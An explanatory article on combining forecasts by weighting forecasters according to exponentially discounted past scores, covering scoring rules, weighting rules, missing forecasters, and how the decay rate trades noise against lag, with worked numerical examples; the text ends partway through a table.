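# Weighting forecasters by their discounted past scores: how the decay rate and the update window shape the combined forecast

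## Why weight forecasters by their past results, and why let old results fade?

Forecast combination means averaging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Economists combine predictions of inflation and growth this way, and epidemiologists combine predictions of cases and deaths. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its true weight. The modern literature grew out of a 1969 study by Bates and Granger. Some combinations weight all forecasters equally, while others give more weight to those with better past results. Some of the latter also count old results less than new ones, so the weights change as outcomes arrive.

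Averaging forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel, and you don't need to know which forecaster is better to benefit. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero in the long run, and each one's errors have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the error of the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.8, and if the two forecasters always make the same error, it does not fall at all. Real forecasters tend to err together. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters polls economists, most of them in business, every quarter. In its data, *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2010) found quarters in which almost everyone was too high and others in which almost everyone was too low.

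The plain average, which gives each of K forecasters a weight of 1/K, is the benchmark for other weighting schemes, and it is hard to beat. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed the first twenty years of work and found that simple combinations often did reasonably well against complex ones. Three decades later, Wang and colleagues' review reports the same pattern under the name "forecast combination puzzle": weighting schemes that should do better than the simple average in theory often do worse in practice. This is partly because equal weights require no estimation, whereas noise in estimated weights reduces accuracy. The puzzle persists with newer methods. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two standard families of time-series models beat their plain average in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

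### What counts as a good forecast

Weighting forecasters by their past results requires a score, a number that measures how good a forecast was once the outcome is known. If lower is better, the score is called a loss.

The usual loss for a forecast of a quantity is the squared error. A forecaster who predicts inflation of 3% when it turns out to be 2.5% has a squared error of 0.25. One who misses by 1.5 points has a squared error of 2.25, so an error three times as large produces a loss nine times as large.

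A hit is much cruder. It is 1 if the forecast got the direction or side right and 0 if it did not, regardless of the size of the error. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) uses hits for company revenue, with the average of the analysts' forecasts as the reference value. Suppose that average is $100 million and the company reports $102 million. An analyst who forecast $101 million scores a hit, and so does one who forecast $130 million. An analyst who forecast $99 million scores a miss, despite being off by only $3 million. Ignoring the size of the error can be the right choice. The paper cites earlier work by Skinner and Sloan, who found that share prices drop disproportionately when a company falls even slightly short of expectations.

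Probability forecasts need scores other than hits. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the Brier score for a yes-or-no event as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is 0.36 for rain and 1.20 for a dry day in this example. Both are losses, so lower is better, and both are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Hits give no such incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% both score 1 if the event happens.

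The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score never exceeds 1, while the log score is infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to something that then happened. Fading old results cannot repair an infinite score, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite.

The Brier and log scores can also disagree about who did better. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a football match that Brazil wins. A cautious forecaster had given Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, while a bolder one had given 55%, 45% and 0%. On the Brier score, extended to three outcomes and halved, the cautious forecaster does better, with 0.19 against 0.20 (lower is better), although the bolder one gave the actual result a higher probability. On the log score, the bolder forecaster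 does better, with 0.60 against 0.69. This reversal can't happen with only two possible outcomes, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore affects how much weight each forecaster gets.

### The case for unequal weights, and for forgetting

If forecasters differ in skill, equal weights give the weaker ones too much influence. Suppose again that two unbiased forecasters have independent errors, but now with variances of 1 and 4. The simple average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better forecaster's variance of 1. The best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance, as van Eijk and Ghosh set out. Here those weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and they reduce the variance of the combined error to 0.8.

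That example favors unequal weights because a fourfold difference in variance is large. If the variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and they give a variance of 0.6, against 0.625 for the simple average. That is a gain of 4%, and only for someone who already knows the variances. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a similar result by Elliott and Liao. Under restrictions on the forecast errors that fit the data, the gain from the best possible weights can be small even when the weights don't have to be estimated.

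Some forecasters are nonetheless better than others. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters by Brier score on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and finds a gap that persisted over the years. The ranking seems to use the same forecasts as the comparison, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Clearer evidence comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many research teams. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) found that a few of the Hub's models were consistently good at predicting deaths. In nearly every week, a combination that weighted models by their recent scores beat an equally weighted median of all the forecasts.

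The same hub also gives a reason to let old results fade. One of the strongest models for predicting cases, LNQ-ens1, stopped contributing in June 2021, and the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, only Karlen-pypm predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Its average score over two years would have been a poor guide to its performance at either time.

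Conditions can also change more slowly. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, use exchange rates as an example. Investors may attribute a currency's movements to one economic variable for a while and then to another, so a model built around the first variable predicts well until their attention shifts. An abrupt change in the process being forecast is called a structural break, and after one, a long record of good forecasts may be of very little use.

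Faster forgetting would not necessarily have solved the hub's problem. Ray and colleagues computed weights from the previous 12 weeks of scores, and for cases this raised a model's weight just as its performance collapsed. In the prospective evaluation, from May 2021 to March 2022, the weighted combinations did worse than the equally weighted ones on cases but better on deaths. They also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week, and found only a weak relation between one week's best weights and the next week's. If that is right, probably no decay rate or window would have worked well for cases. Letting old results fade helps when forecasters' skill changes, but slowly enough that last month's scores are still a guide to this month's.

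A score's age is also only a stand-in for its relevance. In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, Rich and Tracy (2021) studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They related each participant's accuracy to the group's average accuracy in the same survey round, which let them separate general ability from performance when forecasting gets hard. They found systematic differences, but the ranking depended on conditions, with some participants doing relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. Discounting by age handles this badly because, when a crisis arrives, the most informative scores may be those from the last crisis, which have mostly faded by then.

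### How much of a record is luck

The main worry about weighting forecasters by past results is that a short record is mostly luck. MacKay works out the size of this problem for the Brier score, using questions whose true probability is 50%. One forecaster always says 50% and another always says 60%. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by 0.01, but luck moves the difference between their scores on a single question by about 0.1. Over 100 questions the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of coming out ahead, and it takes 400 questions to bring that down to 2%. By the same calculation, the chance over 20 questions is about a third, counting a tie as half a win.

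Twenty is the average number of forecasts that a participant in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters supplied between 1968 and 2009, according to D'Agostino and colleagues. To test for skill, they randomly reassigned each quarter's actual forecast errors among that quarter's participants and computed what everybody's record would then have looked like, repeating this 1,000 times. The best forecasters' real records mostly looked like the shuffled ones, which gives little sign that they were better than the others. Among participants with at least ten forecasts, though, the very best beat chance on two of the four targets. The evidence was clearer for a small group at the bottom, who did far worse than chance could explain.

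Rich and Tracy have doubts about this kind of test because it divides each squared error by that quarter's average, which heavily penalises a large error in an easy quarter and gives little credit for a small error in a hard one. Their own results point to more lasting differences between forecasters. But even if these differences exist, someone setting weights has to find them in a few dozen scores at best. It seems easier to identify a really bad forecaster than the best of the good ones. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup prediction tournament by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, estimated that confidence would require a margin of about 0.02, and concluded that luck had probably decided it.

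Fading old results makes this worse because it shortens the record. Recent scores are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, so every scheme of this kind has to trade relevance against the amount of data.

### Four choices and some notation

Building such a scheme means choosing which score to use, how fast old scores fade, how to convert scores into weights, and how often to recompute the weights. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to one.

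Past scores are commonly converted to weights in two ways. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) describes weights proportional to the inverse of each forecaster's past loss, so that losses of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. These weights are undefined if a forecaster's loss is zero, which can easily happen when forecasts are scored as hits or misses over a short run. The other method makes each weight proportional to exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. If two forecasters' losses differ by 1, then η = 1 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, and η = 0.1 gives 52.5% and 47.5%. At η = 0, the weights are equal regardless of past losses.

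One can recompute the weights after every outcome or much less often. Ray and colleagues did it weekly. The update window is the interval between recomputations, during which the weights stay fixed while new scores accumulate. It is separate from how far back the record of scores reaches.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | discount factor | multiplies a past score for each period that passes; between 0 and 1 | 0.9 per week |
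| λ | decay rate | the same thing on another scale, λ = −ln γ; larger means faster forgetting | 0.105 |
| f | update window | number of periods between two recomputations of the weights | 4 weeks |
| g | per-update discount factor | multiplies the old record at each recomputation, g = γ^f | 0.656 |
| η | learning rate | how strongly a difference in past score becomes a difference in weight | 0.1 |

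According to Bernaciak and Griffin, a score eleven periods older than the newest one is about 2% as important when the discount factor γ is 0.7, and about 31% as important when γ is 0.9.

Notation varies between papers. Bernaciak and Griffin write α for the discount factor. Van Eijk and Ghosh use λ, as in the table, but call it a discounting factor. Wang and colleagues use γ, a number of at least 1 that inflates recent errors instead of shrinking old ones, so 1.11 in their formula corresponds to 0.9 here.

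## How does the calculation run, step by step?

In its simplest form, the scheme keeps one running score, S, for each forecaster. Everyone starts with S = 0 and the same weight. At the end of each update window, the calculation has four steps:

1. Count each forecaster's hits in the window that has just ended.
2. Shrink the old score and add the new hits: new S = hits + g × old S.
3. Divide each forecaster's S by the sum of all the scores. The results are the new weights, which sum to one.
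4. Combine the forecasts with these weights until the next window ends, then return to step 1.

S already includes the old hits, so the calculation doesn't need to store them. If g is 0.8, a hit from the latest window counts as 1, one from the window before as 0.8, and one from the window before that as 0.64.

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, each make 10 up-or-down calls per window, and g is 0.8.

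| Window | Hits (A, B, C) | Score S (A, B, C) | New weights (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 5 | 7, 5, 5 | 0.412, 0.294, 0.294 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 6 | 11.6, 9, 10 | 0.379, 0.294, 0.327 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 5 | 13.28, 14.2, 13 | 0.328, 0.351, 0.321 |

A's last score, for example, is 4 + 0.8 × 11.6 = 13.28. A and B each have 17 hits out of 30, but B gets more weight because it did best in the latest window.

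If the forecasts are numbers, the weights go into an average. If they are up-or-down calls, the weights go into a vote, and the side with more than half the total weight wins. With three forecasters, the weights in the last row give the same result as a simple majority vote, because no forecaster has more than half the weight and any two outvote the third. In a larger group, weights this close to equal can change the result only when the vote is close.

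### A published version: dynABE

Dong (2019), in *Dynamic Advisor-Based Ensemble (dynABE)*, used this calculation to predict whether the shares of three cobalt-related companies would rise or fall. Dong sorted the input data into three areas (macroeconomics, production costs and the metal market) and built an "advisor" for each. Each advisor used machine-learning models to produce four sets of predictions, which made 12 forecasters to weight. Dong trained the models on data from 2015 and tested them on 2016 and the first half of 2017. During the test, the models stayed fixed and only their weights in the combined forecast changed.

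dynABE has three settings. The update frequency, f, is the number of trading days between two updates. The decay rate multiplies the old score at each update, so it is g in the notation used here, although Dong writes it as γ. The third setting, the diversity bias, gives extra credit for being right when others are wrong. A correct call earns 1/(1 + b × m), where b is the diversity bias and m is the number of other forecasters who were also right that day. At b = 0 every hit counts as 1. At b = 1, a forecaster who is right alone still earns 1, but one who is right along with three others earns 0.25.

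A large b strongly favors forecasters who disagree with the group. At b = 10, one lone hit counts as much as 51 hits shared with five others. It is hard to see how such a weighting would separate insightful forecasters from those who were lucky once.

Dong fixed the decay at 0.8 for simplicity. For the other two settings, Dong tried nine common combinations (f of 3, 5 or 10 with b of 0, 1 or 10), then searched a wider grid for the best one, using the same days as the reported results. Dong acknowledges that this is not a way to choose settings, but the paper's headline numbers come from that search. The table shows the percentage of days on which each method got the direction wrong.

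| Company | Best single forecaster of the 12 | Random forest | dynABE, nine common settings | dynABE, best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinchuan | 33.86% | 34.12% | 32.35–33.86% | 31.12% (f = 5, b = 5) |
| Sumitomo | 31.67% | 38.06% | 31.71–34.08% | 31.61% (f = 12, b = 0) |
| Zijin | 40.00% | 39.72% | 40.28–42.58% | 37.19% (f = 40, b = 31) |

Random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the strongest of the three standard models Dong used for comparison. With common settings, dynABE matched or beat the best single forecaster for Jinchuan, fell slightly short of it for Sumitomo, and did worse than both the best forecaster and the random forest for Zijin. Coming close to the best forecaster is still a respectable result, because nobody would have known in advance which of the 12 it was.

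The gains from the best settings are harder to trust. The best result for Zijin came from updating only every 40 days with a diversity bias of 31, far from the values Dong considers normal. Dong also leaves the first f days out of dynABE's error rate, because the weights are still equal then. The percentages are consistent with test periods of 381 days for Jinchuan and 360 for each of the others, so dynABE's best result for Zijin covers about 320 days while the competing methods' results cover 360. Over 360 days, an error rate of one-third has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Methods tested on the same days share some of that random error, but most of the gaps in the table are still too small to be good evidence of real differences.

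Dong does not report how an equally weighted vote of the same 12 forecasters would have done, or what happens with a decay other than 0.8. The results therefore can't show whether unequal weights or discounting older scores helped. Pooling 12 forecasts might account for all of the improvement.

The trading results need even more caution. A strategy that held Sumitomo's shares only when dynABE predicted a rise returned 359.55% a year, assuming that it could always trade at the closing price. Dong reports that the strategy's value never fell. Since about a third of the daily predictions were wrong, that is possible only if nearly all the mistakes were rises that dynABE failed to predict, which seems unlikely.

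In the test, dynABE's cumulative accuracy rose at first for all three companies, but the rise did not always last. For Sumitomo in particular, accuracy then declined steadily. Dong suspects that the patterns the models had learned from 2015 were going out of date. Reweighting can't help much when all the forecasters get worse together, and the models then need retraining.

### Three ways to turn scores into weights

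Weights proportional to hits stay close to equal even when the forecasters differ a lot, because a coin-flipper still earns half the credit of a perfect forecaster. Dong's production-cost advisor was wrong about Sumitomo on roughly 44% of days, against 32% for the macroeconomic advisor. If the weights were based on plain hits over the whole test, the production-cost advisor would still get about 30% of the total, slightly less than an equal third. Two forecasters with hit rates of 60% and 50% get weights of 0.545 and 0.455, however long their records are.

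The step that turns past errors into weights is easy to replace without changing the rest of the calculation. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026), a paper on interest rates, compares eleven combination schemes that use the same 24 months of past errors and differ only in this step.

The main alternative for numerical forecasts makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the forecaster's discounted squared error. The idea goes back to Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They proposed five rules, which Wang and colleagues set out in general form. One discounts old squared errors, as here. Another uses only the most recent errors, and a third blends each new set of weights with the previous one. The remaining two also use the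 correlations between forecasters' errors. Follow-up studies found that combinations did better without the correlations, which are hard to estimate well, so there is good reason to score each forecaster separately.

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, applied a later version of the discounted rule to economic growth. In earlier work they had raised the average squared error to a power k before inverting it. Setting k = 0 gives equal weights, and k = 1 gives the plain inverse rule. If two forecasters have average squared errors of 1 and 4, increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the better forecaster's weight from 0.8 to 0.94.

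The inverse rule also works for up-or-down calls if a miss counts as a squared error of 1 and a hit as 0. The discounted squared error is then the discounted number of misses. In the worked example, these are 11.12 for A, 10.2 for B and 11.4 for C, which give inverse weights of 0.326, 0.356 and 0.318. These are close to the proportional weights because hits and misses are about equally common when hit rates are near 50%. The two rules differ more when a forecaster is very accurate. For example, hit rates of 90% and 50% give proportional weights of 0.64 and 0.36 but inverse weights of 0.83 and 0.17.

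Exponential weights are proportional to exp(η × S). The sign is positive because a higher score is better; a loss would need a minus sign. With η = 0.5, the example scores give weights of 0.290, 0.459 and 0.252. If A forecasts growth of 1%, B 3% and C 2%, the combined forecasts are as follows.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00% |
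| Proportional to discounted hits | 0.328 | 0.351 | 0.321 | 2.02% |
| Inverse to discounted misses | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.318 | 2.03% |
| Exponential, η = 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.459 | 0.252 | 2.17% |

Exponential weights depend on the difference between two scores, while proportional and inverse weights depend on their ratio. This is why exponential weights can concentrate on one forecaster. With 10 calls per window and g = 0.8, the score of a forecaster who is right 60% of the time settles at 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30, and that of one who is right half the time settles at 25. The proportional weights are then 0.545 and 0.455, but the exponential weights are 0.92 and 0.08. A smaller learning rate brings the exponential weights closer together, and η = 0.1 gives 0.62 and 0.38.

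A single good window also raises a forecaster's exponential weight much more than its proportional weight. In the example, B's seven hits in window 3 raise its exponential weight from 0.158 to 0.459, but its proportional weight only from 0.294 to 0.351.

The effect of a learning rate η depends on the scale of the score. Van Eijk and Ghosh divide the discount factors by their sum, which turns a discounted total into a discounted average. In the example, the scores become hit rates of 54.4%, 58.2% and 53.3%. The proportional and inverse weights stay the same, but with η = 0.5 the exponential weights become almost equal, at 0.332, 0.338 and 0.330. Recovering the original weights requires η = 12.2. Some applications fix η in advance. Wang and colleagues describe a common way of averaging statistical models that sets η = 0.5 and uses the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes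 extra parameters, as the loss. The theory of exponential weights explains the reasons for choosing a particular η.

Van Eijk and Ghosh search for the weights that would have given the combined forecast the lowest discounted loss, rather than scoring each forecaster separately. They use a smooth loss because a hit jumps from 0 to 1, so small changes in the weights usually leave the number of hits unchanged and don't indicate which way to adjust them. This approach can account for forecasters who err together, but it must estimate all the weights jointly from the same short record.

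### Starting up, joining late and skipping periods

With no scores yet, equal weights are the natural starting point. dynABE uses them for its first window and returns to them if no forecaster has scored any hits. The first update is the most erratic because it depends on a single window. In the example, seven hits out of ten raise A's weight from 0.333 to 0.412. Starting everyone at a typical forecaster's score instead of zero reduces this jump. If all three start at 25, the score at which a forecaster who is right half the time settles, A's weight after the first window is only 0.351. Another remedy is to wait for more forecasts before setting the weights by score. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, used the first 30 forecasts to set the initial weights in their study of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

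Their main subject was the harder problem of forecasters coming and going. They divided the survey's participants into frequent ones, who took part at least 75% of the time, and infrequent ones. A frequent participant who answered one quarter had an 84% chance of answering the next. After a missed quarter, the chance of returning in the next one was 41% for frequent participants and 3% for infrequent ones.

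Adding up hits treats a missing forecast as a wrong one. Suppose C skips window 4 while A and B get five hits each. C's score shrinks to 10.4 and its weight falls from 0.321 to 0.245, although nothing new is known about C's skill. Dividing each forecaster's discounted hits by the discounted number of forecasts they made avoids this. C's hit rate then stays at 53.3%, and its weight after the window is 0.330. During the absence, A and B can share C's weight in proportion to their own. Capistrán and Timmermann's results suggest that penalizing absence would be a mistake, because past accuracy in their data had very little to do with who dropped out of the survey.

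Hit rates cause the opposite problem by giving newcomers too much weight. Suppose A, B and C each get five hits in window 4, while D joins and gets eight. If the weights depend on total hits, D gets only 0.144, despite having the best results in the window. If they depend on hit rates, D gets 0.333, the largest weight, after just 10 calls. As a compromise, D can start with the average of the others' old scores, which gives it 0.284, slightly more than the 0.25 it would get under equal weights.

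Capistrán and Timmermann instead weight forecasters by the inverse of their mean squared error only if they have a long enough record, and give the others equal weights. In their simulation of a survey with gaps like those in the real one, this method's results moved closer to those of the simple average. They also tested methods that estimate weights by regression, which require the same forecasters to take part throughout a stretch of quarters. In about a third of the simulated periods, too few forecasters met this requirement, so the calculation used equal weights instead.

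A third option is to fill in the missing forecasts. Van Eijk and Ghosh model each analyst's forecasts as drifting back toward that analyst's own average, and they draw many plausible values for each missing forecast so that the combined forecast reflects the uncertainty. They assume that forecasts go missing at random, which may not hold if analysts stay silent when a company is especially hard to predict.

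Weighting schemes that don't explicitly fill in missing forecasts still do so implicitly. Lahiri, Peng and Zhao (2013) showed in *Machine Learning and Forecast Combination in Incomplete Panels* that the implied values differ between algorithms, so comparing algorithms partly measures how each one handles gaps. They filled the gaps explicitly before comparing methods. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* instead uses a Bayesian model that keeps an estimate for every forecaster, including absent ones. On the European Central Bank's survey, this gave smoother inflation forecasts than equal weights did, especially when many participants were joining and leaving.

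Some schemes also set a minimum weight. A simple way is to mix in equal weights by multiplying each calculated weight by 1 − ε and adding ε/K, where K is the number of forecasters. With three forecasters and ε = 0.3, everyone gets at least 0.1, and the exponential weights in the example become 0.303, 0.421 and 0.276. The minimum is mainly useful if the leading forecaster suddenly fails, because the others still have some weight when that happens. Forecasters can recover from poor past scores without it, because discounting shrinks old gaps. If g is 0.8 and two forecasters do equally well from now on, a gap of 10 hits between them shrinks to 3.3 after five updates.

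Another option is to drop weak forecasters completely. The method in *Local predictability in high dimensions* uses discounted past performance to select a group of forecasts, weights that group equally and gives the rest zero weight. A dropped forecast can return later only if someone keeps collecting and scoring it.

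## What does the decay rate control?

The discount factor γ sets how much of a forecaster's record comes from recent results. If one new score arrives per period and the record is long, the newest score makes up a share 1 − γ of the record, and a score that is k periods old makes up (1 − γ)γ^k. The newest score's share is 2% at γ = 0.98 and 20% at γ = 0.8, and it approaches 100% as γ approaches zero. The decay rate λ is close to this share when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.98, λ is 0.0202.

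It is easier to judge how long past scores affect the weights when the decay rate is given as a length of time or a number of scores, rather than as a factor like 0.98.

### Half-life, mean age and effective sample size

The half-life H is the time it takes a score to lose half its influence. Solving γ^H = 0.5 gives H = ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is about 34 periods at γ = 0.98. Half-lives in finance range from a few days to several hundred, according to *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026). The suggested decay factor in RiskMetrics, a method for measuring financial risk, is 0.94, which *A Simple Method for Predicting Covariance Matrices of Financial Returns* (2023) converts to a half-life of about 11 days.

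The same factor can give very different half-lives in calendar time, depending on the length of a period. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis, 2019) reviews the usual settings for dynamic model averaging, which combines many regression models and lets their weights change over time. Researchers who discount old results in this method mostly use factors of 0.95 or 0.99. A factor of 0.99 gives a half-life of 69 days with daily data, but 17 years with quarterly data like the house prices in that paper.

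The mean age of a record is the average age of its scores, weighted by their shares. If the newest score has age zero, the mean age is γ/(1 − γ), or 49 periods at γ = 0.98. It is longer than the half-life because very old scores keep a little weight and pull the average up.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted scores whose average would be as noisy as the discounted average. If the scores are independent and each has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Here that sum is (1 − γ)²/(1 − γ²), which simplifies to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). A plain average of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the discounted average is equivalent to a plain average of n = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) scores. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (Movellan, 2015) derives the formula this way. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time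 Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) gets the same result from a general formula for weighted samples, often credited to Leslie Kish.

| γ | Newest score's share | Half-life (periods) | Mean age (periods) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 3.1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13.5 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 34.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69.0 | 99 | 199 |

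Collecting more history doesn't raise these sample sizes. At γ = 0.98, ten years of daily scores are still equivalent to only 99 equally weighted ones.

The effective sample size of a short record may be smaller than the figure in the table. After t scores, it is the tabulated value times (1 − γ^t)/(1 + γ^t). A record of 20 scores, the average in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, is equivalent to 19.7 equally weighted scores at γ = 0.98, so discounting has almost no effect. At γ = 0.8 it is equivalent to 8.8. The shares in a short record also need rescaling to sum to one. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) does this by replacing 1 − γ with (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^t).

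The effective sample size can also overstate the evidence if scores are not independent. Suppose a forecaster predicts every day whether a share price will be higher in 20 days. Consecutive forecasts cover almost the same period, so they tend to be right or wrong together. An effective sample size of 99 could provide less information than ten independent scores.

When scores arrive at uneven intervals, Movellan discounts them by elapsed time, so a score from t periods ago has weight exp(−λt). The first score after an absence therefore makes up a larger share of the record. At γ = 0.98, a score that comes 34 periods after the previous one makes up 3.8% of the record instead of the usual 2%.

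### The equivalent rolling window

A simpler alternative to discounting is to average the last n scores equally and ignore older ones. The scores in such a window have a mean age of (n − 1)/2. Setting this equal to γ/(1 − γ), the mean age under discounting, gives n = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is also the effective sample size of the discounted record. A window of 99 scores therefore matches a discounted record with γ = 0.98 in both noise and mean age. Solving for γ gives γ = (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the 12-week window that Ray and colleagues used for COVID-19 forecasts corresponds to a weekly discount factor of about 0.85.

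A moving window and a discounted average distribute weight differently. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, compares a window of nine values with a discount factor of 0.8. The discounted average gives more weight than the window to the three newest values, less to the next six, and about 13% of its total weight to all older values.

They also differ in how they treat old scores. In the nine-score window, a score's weight stays at 11% until it leaves and then drops to zero. If the departing score is a hit, a correct new call leaves the hit rate unchanged and a wrong one lowers it by 11 points. If the departing score is a miss, a wrong new call leaves the rate unchanged. The change in the hit rate therefore depends as much on the call from nine periods ago as on the latest one. Nau considers this unwanted noise, and probably worse than overreacting to an unusual new value.

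When hit rates are near 55% and γ = 0.8, the discounted record typically moves by about 10 points per period, against 8 points for the nine-score window, because the newest score counts for more. But all of the discounted record's movement comes from the new score, whereas half of the variance in the window's movement comes from old scores leaving.

A window has the advantage of dropping old results completely. An infinite log score, for example, stays in a discounted record forever but leaves a window after n periods. After an abrupt change in skill, a discounted record with γ = 0.98 gives new scores more weight than a 99-score window does for about 79 periods. Ten periods after the change, new scores carry 18% of the weight in the discounted record, against 10% in the window. After 99 periods, though, the window contains only new scores, while scores from before the change still carry 14%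 of the weight in the discounted record.

### Noise and lag

Faster forgetting makes a record noisier. For a forecaster who is right about 55% of the time, the standard error of the discounted hit rate is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45/n, where n is the effective sample size. The standard error is 5 percentage points at γ = 0.98 and 17 at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8, luck alone puts the forecaster's measured hit rate below 38% or above 72% about a third of the time.

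Weights depend on the gaps between forecasters' scores, which can be noisier than the scores themselves. If two forecasters' hits are independent, the standard error of the gap is 7 points at γ = 0.98. It falls to 5 points if their hits have a correlation of 0.5, since luck that affects both equally doesn't change the gap.

Squared errors are noisy too. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the average of n squared errors has a standard error of √(2/n) times the true mean squared error. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) matches the variance of a discounted average of squares to that of a plain average, and gets the same effective number, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The standard error is therefore about 14% of the true value at γ = 0.98 and 47% at γ = 0.8. It is larger if extreme forecast errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

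Slower forgetting makes a record lag further behind the forecaster's current skill. If skill changes abruptly, then m periods later a share 1 − γ^m of the record reflects the new skill level. Suppose a forecaster's true hit rate drops from 60% to 50%. With γ = 0.98, the discounted hit rate averages 58% after ten periods, and it takes 34 periods to cover half the drop and 114 to cover 90%. With γ = 0.8, covering 90% takes about ten periods.

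A record that decays faster doesn't necessarily make the drop easier to detect. At γ = 0.8, a fall of 10 points is smaller than the standard error of 17, so it would be hard to tell from bad luck. At γ = 0.98, the fall is twice the standard error, but it takes months of daily scores to show up in full. If nothing changes, discounting only adds noise. Wang and colleagues note that schemes favoring recent errors can work quite poorly when the process being forecast is stable, and that a rolling window shouldn't be too short because the weights become too noisy.

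### The best decay when skill drifts

The best compromise between noise and lag depends on how skill changes. In the simplest case to solve, skill follows a random walk, taking a small random step up or down each period with no tendency to return, and each score is the forecaster's current skill plus independent luck. The best discount factor then depends only on q, the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the luck.

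*Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives the full solution, which takes four steps if the variance of a single score is set to 1. Let P be the variance of the error in the skill estimate just before a new score arrives.

1. The new score has a variance of 1, so inverse-variance weights give it a share ω = P/(P + 1).
2. After the new score joins the estimate, the remaining variance is also P/(P + 1), so it equals ω.
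3. Skill then drifts before the next score arrives, which adds q. The new P is ω + q.
4. P settles at a constant value over time, so steps 1 and 3 together give ω = (ω + q)/(ω + q + 1). This simplifies to ω² + qω − q = 0.

The positive solution is ω = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, and the best discount factor is γ = 1 − ω.

For small q, ω is close to √q, the typical drift per period divided by the typical luck in a single score. For hit rates near 55%, the luck in one score has a standard deviation of about 50 points. If skill drifts by 1 point a day, the newest score's share should be about 1/50, so the best γ is about 0.98. A drift of 2 points a day gives 0.96, and half a point gives 0.99. Nau interprets the newest value's share as the fraction of each surprise that the user attributes to a real change rather than a one-off event.

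The result goes back to work on consumer behavior. In 1956, Milton Friedman assumed that people predict their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income, which he justified only informally. In 1960, John Muth found that this is the best possible prediction when income follows a random walk plus noise. QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* works through an example with q = 0.04, where a numerical calculation gives the newest value a share of 0.181, the same as the formula. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derive the same optimum differently and write it as (1 − γ)/√γ = √q.

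The next table shows how γ affects the typical error in an estimated hit rate when the true rate is near 55% and drifts by 1 point a day. Luck contributes a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and lag contributes the drift variance divided by 1 − γ². The total error is the square root of the sum of these two variances.

| γ | Error from luck (points) | Error from lag (points) | Total error (points) |
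|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.6 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
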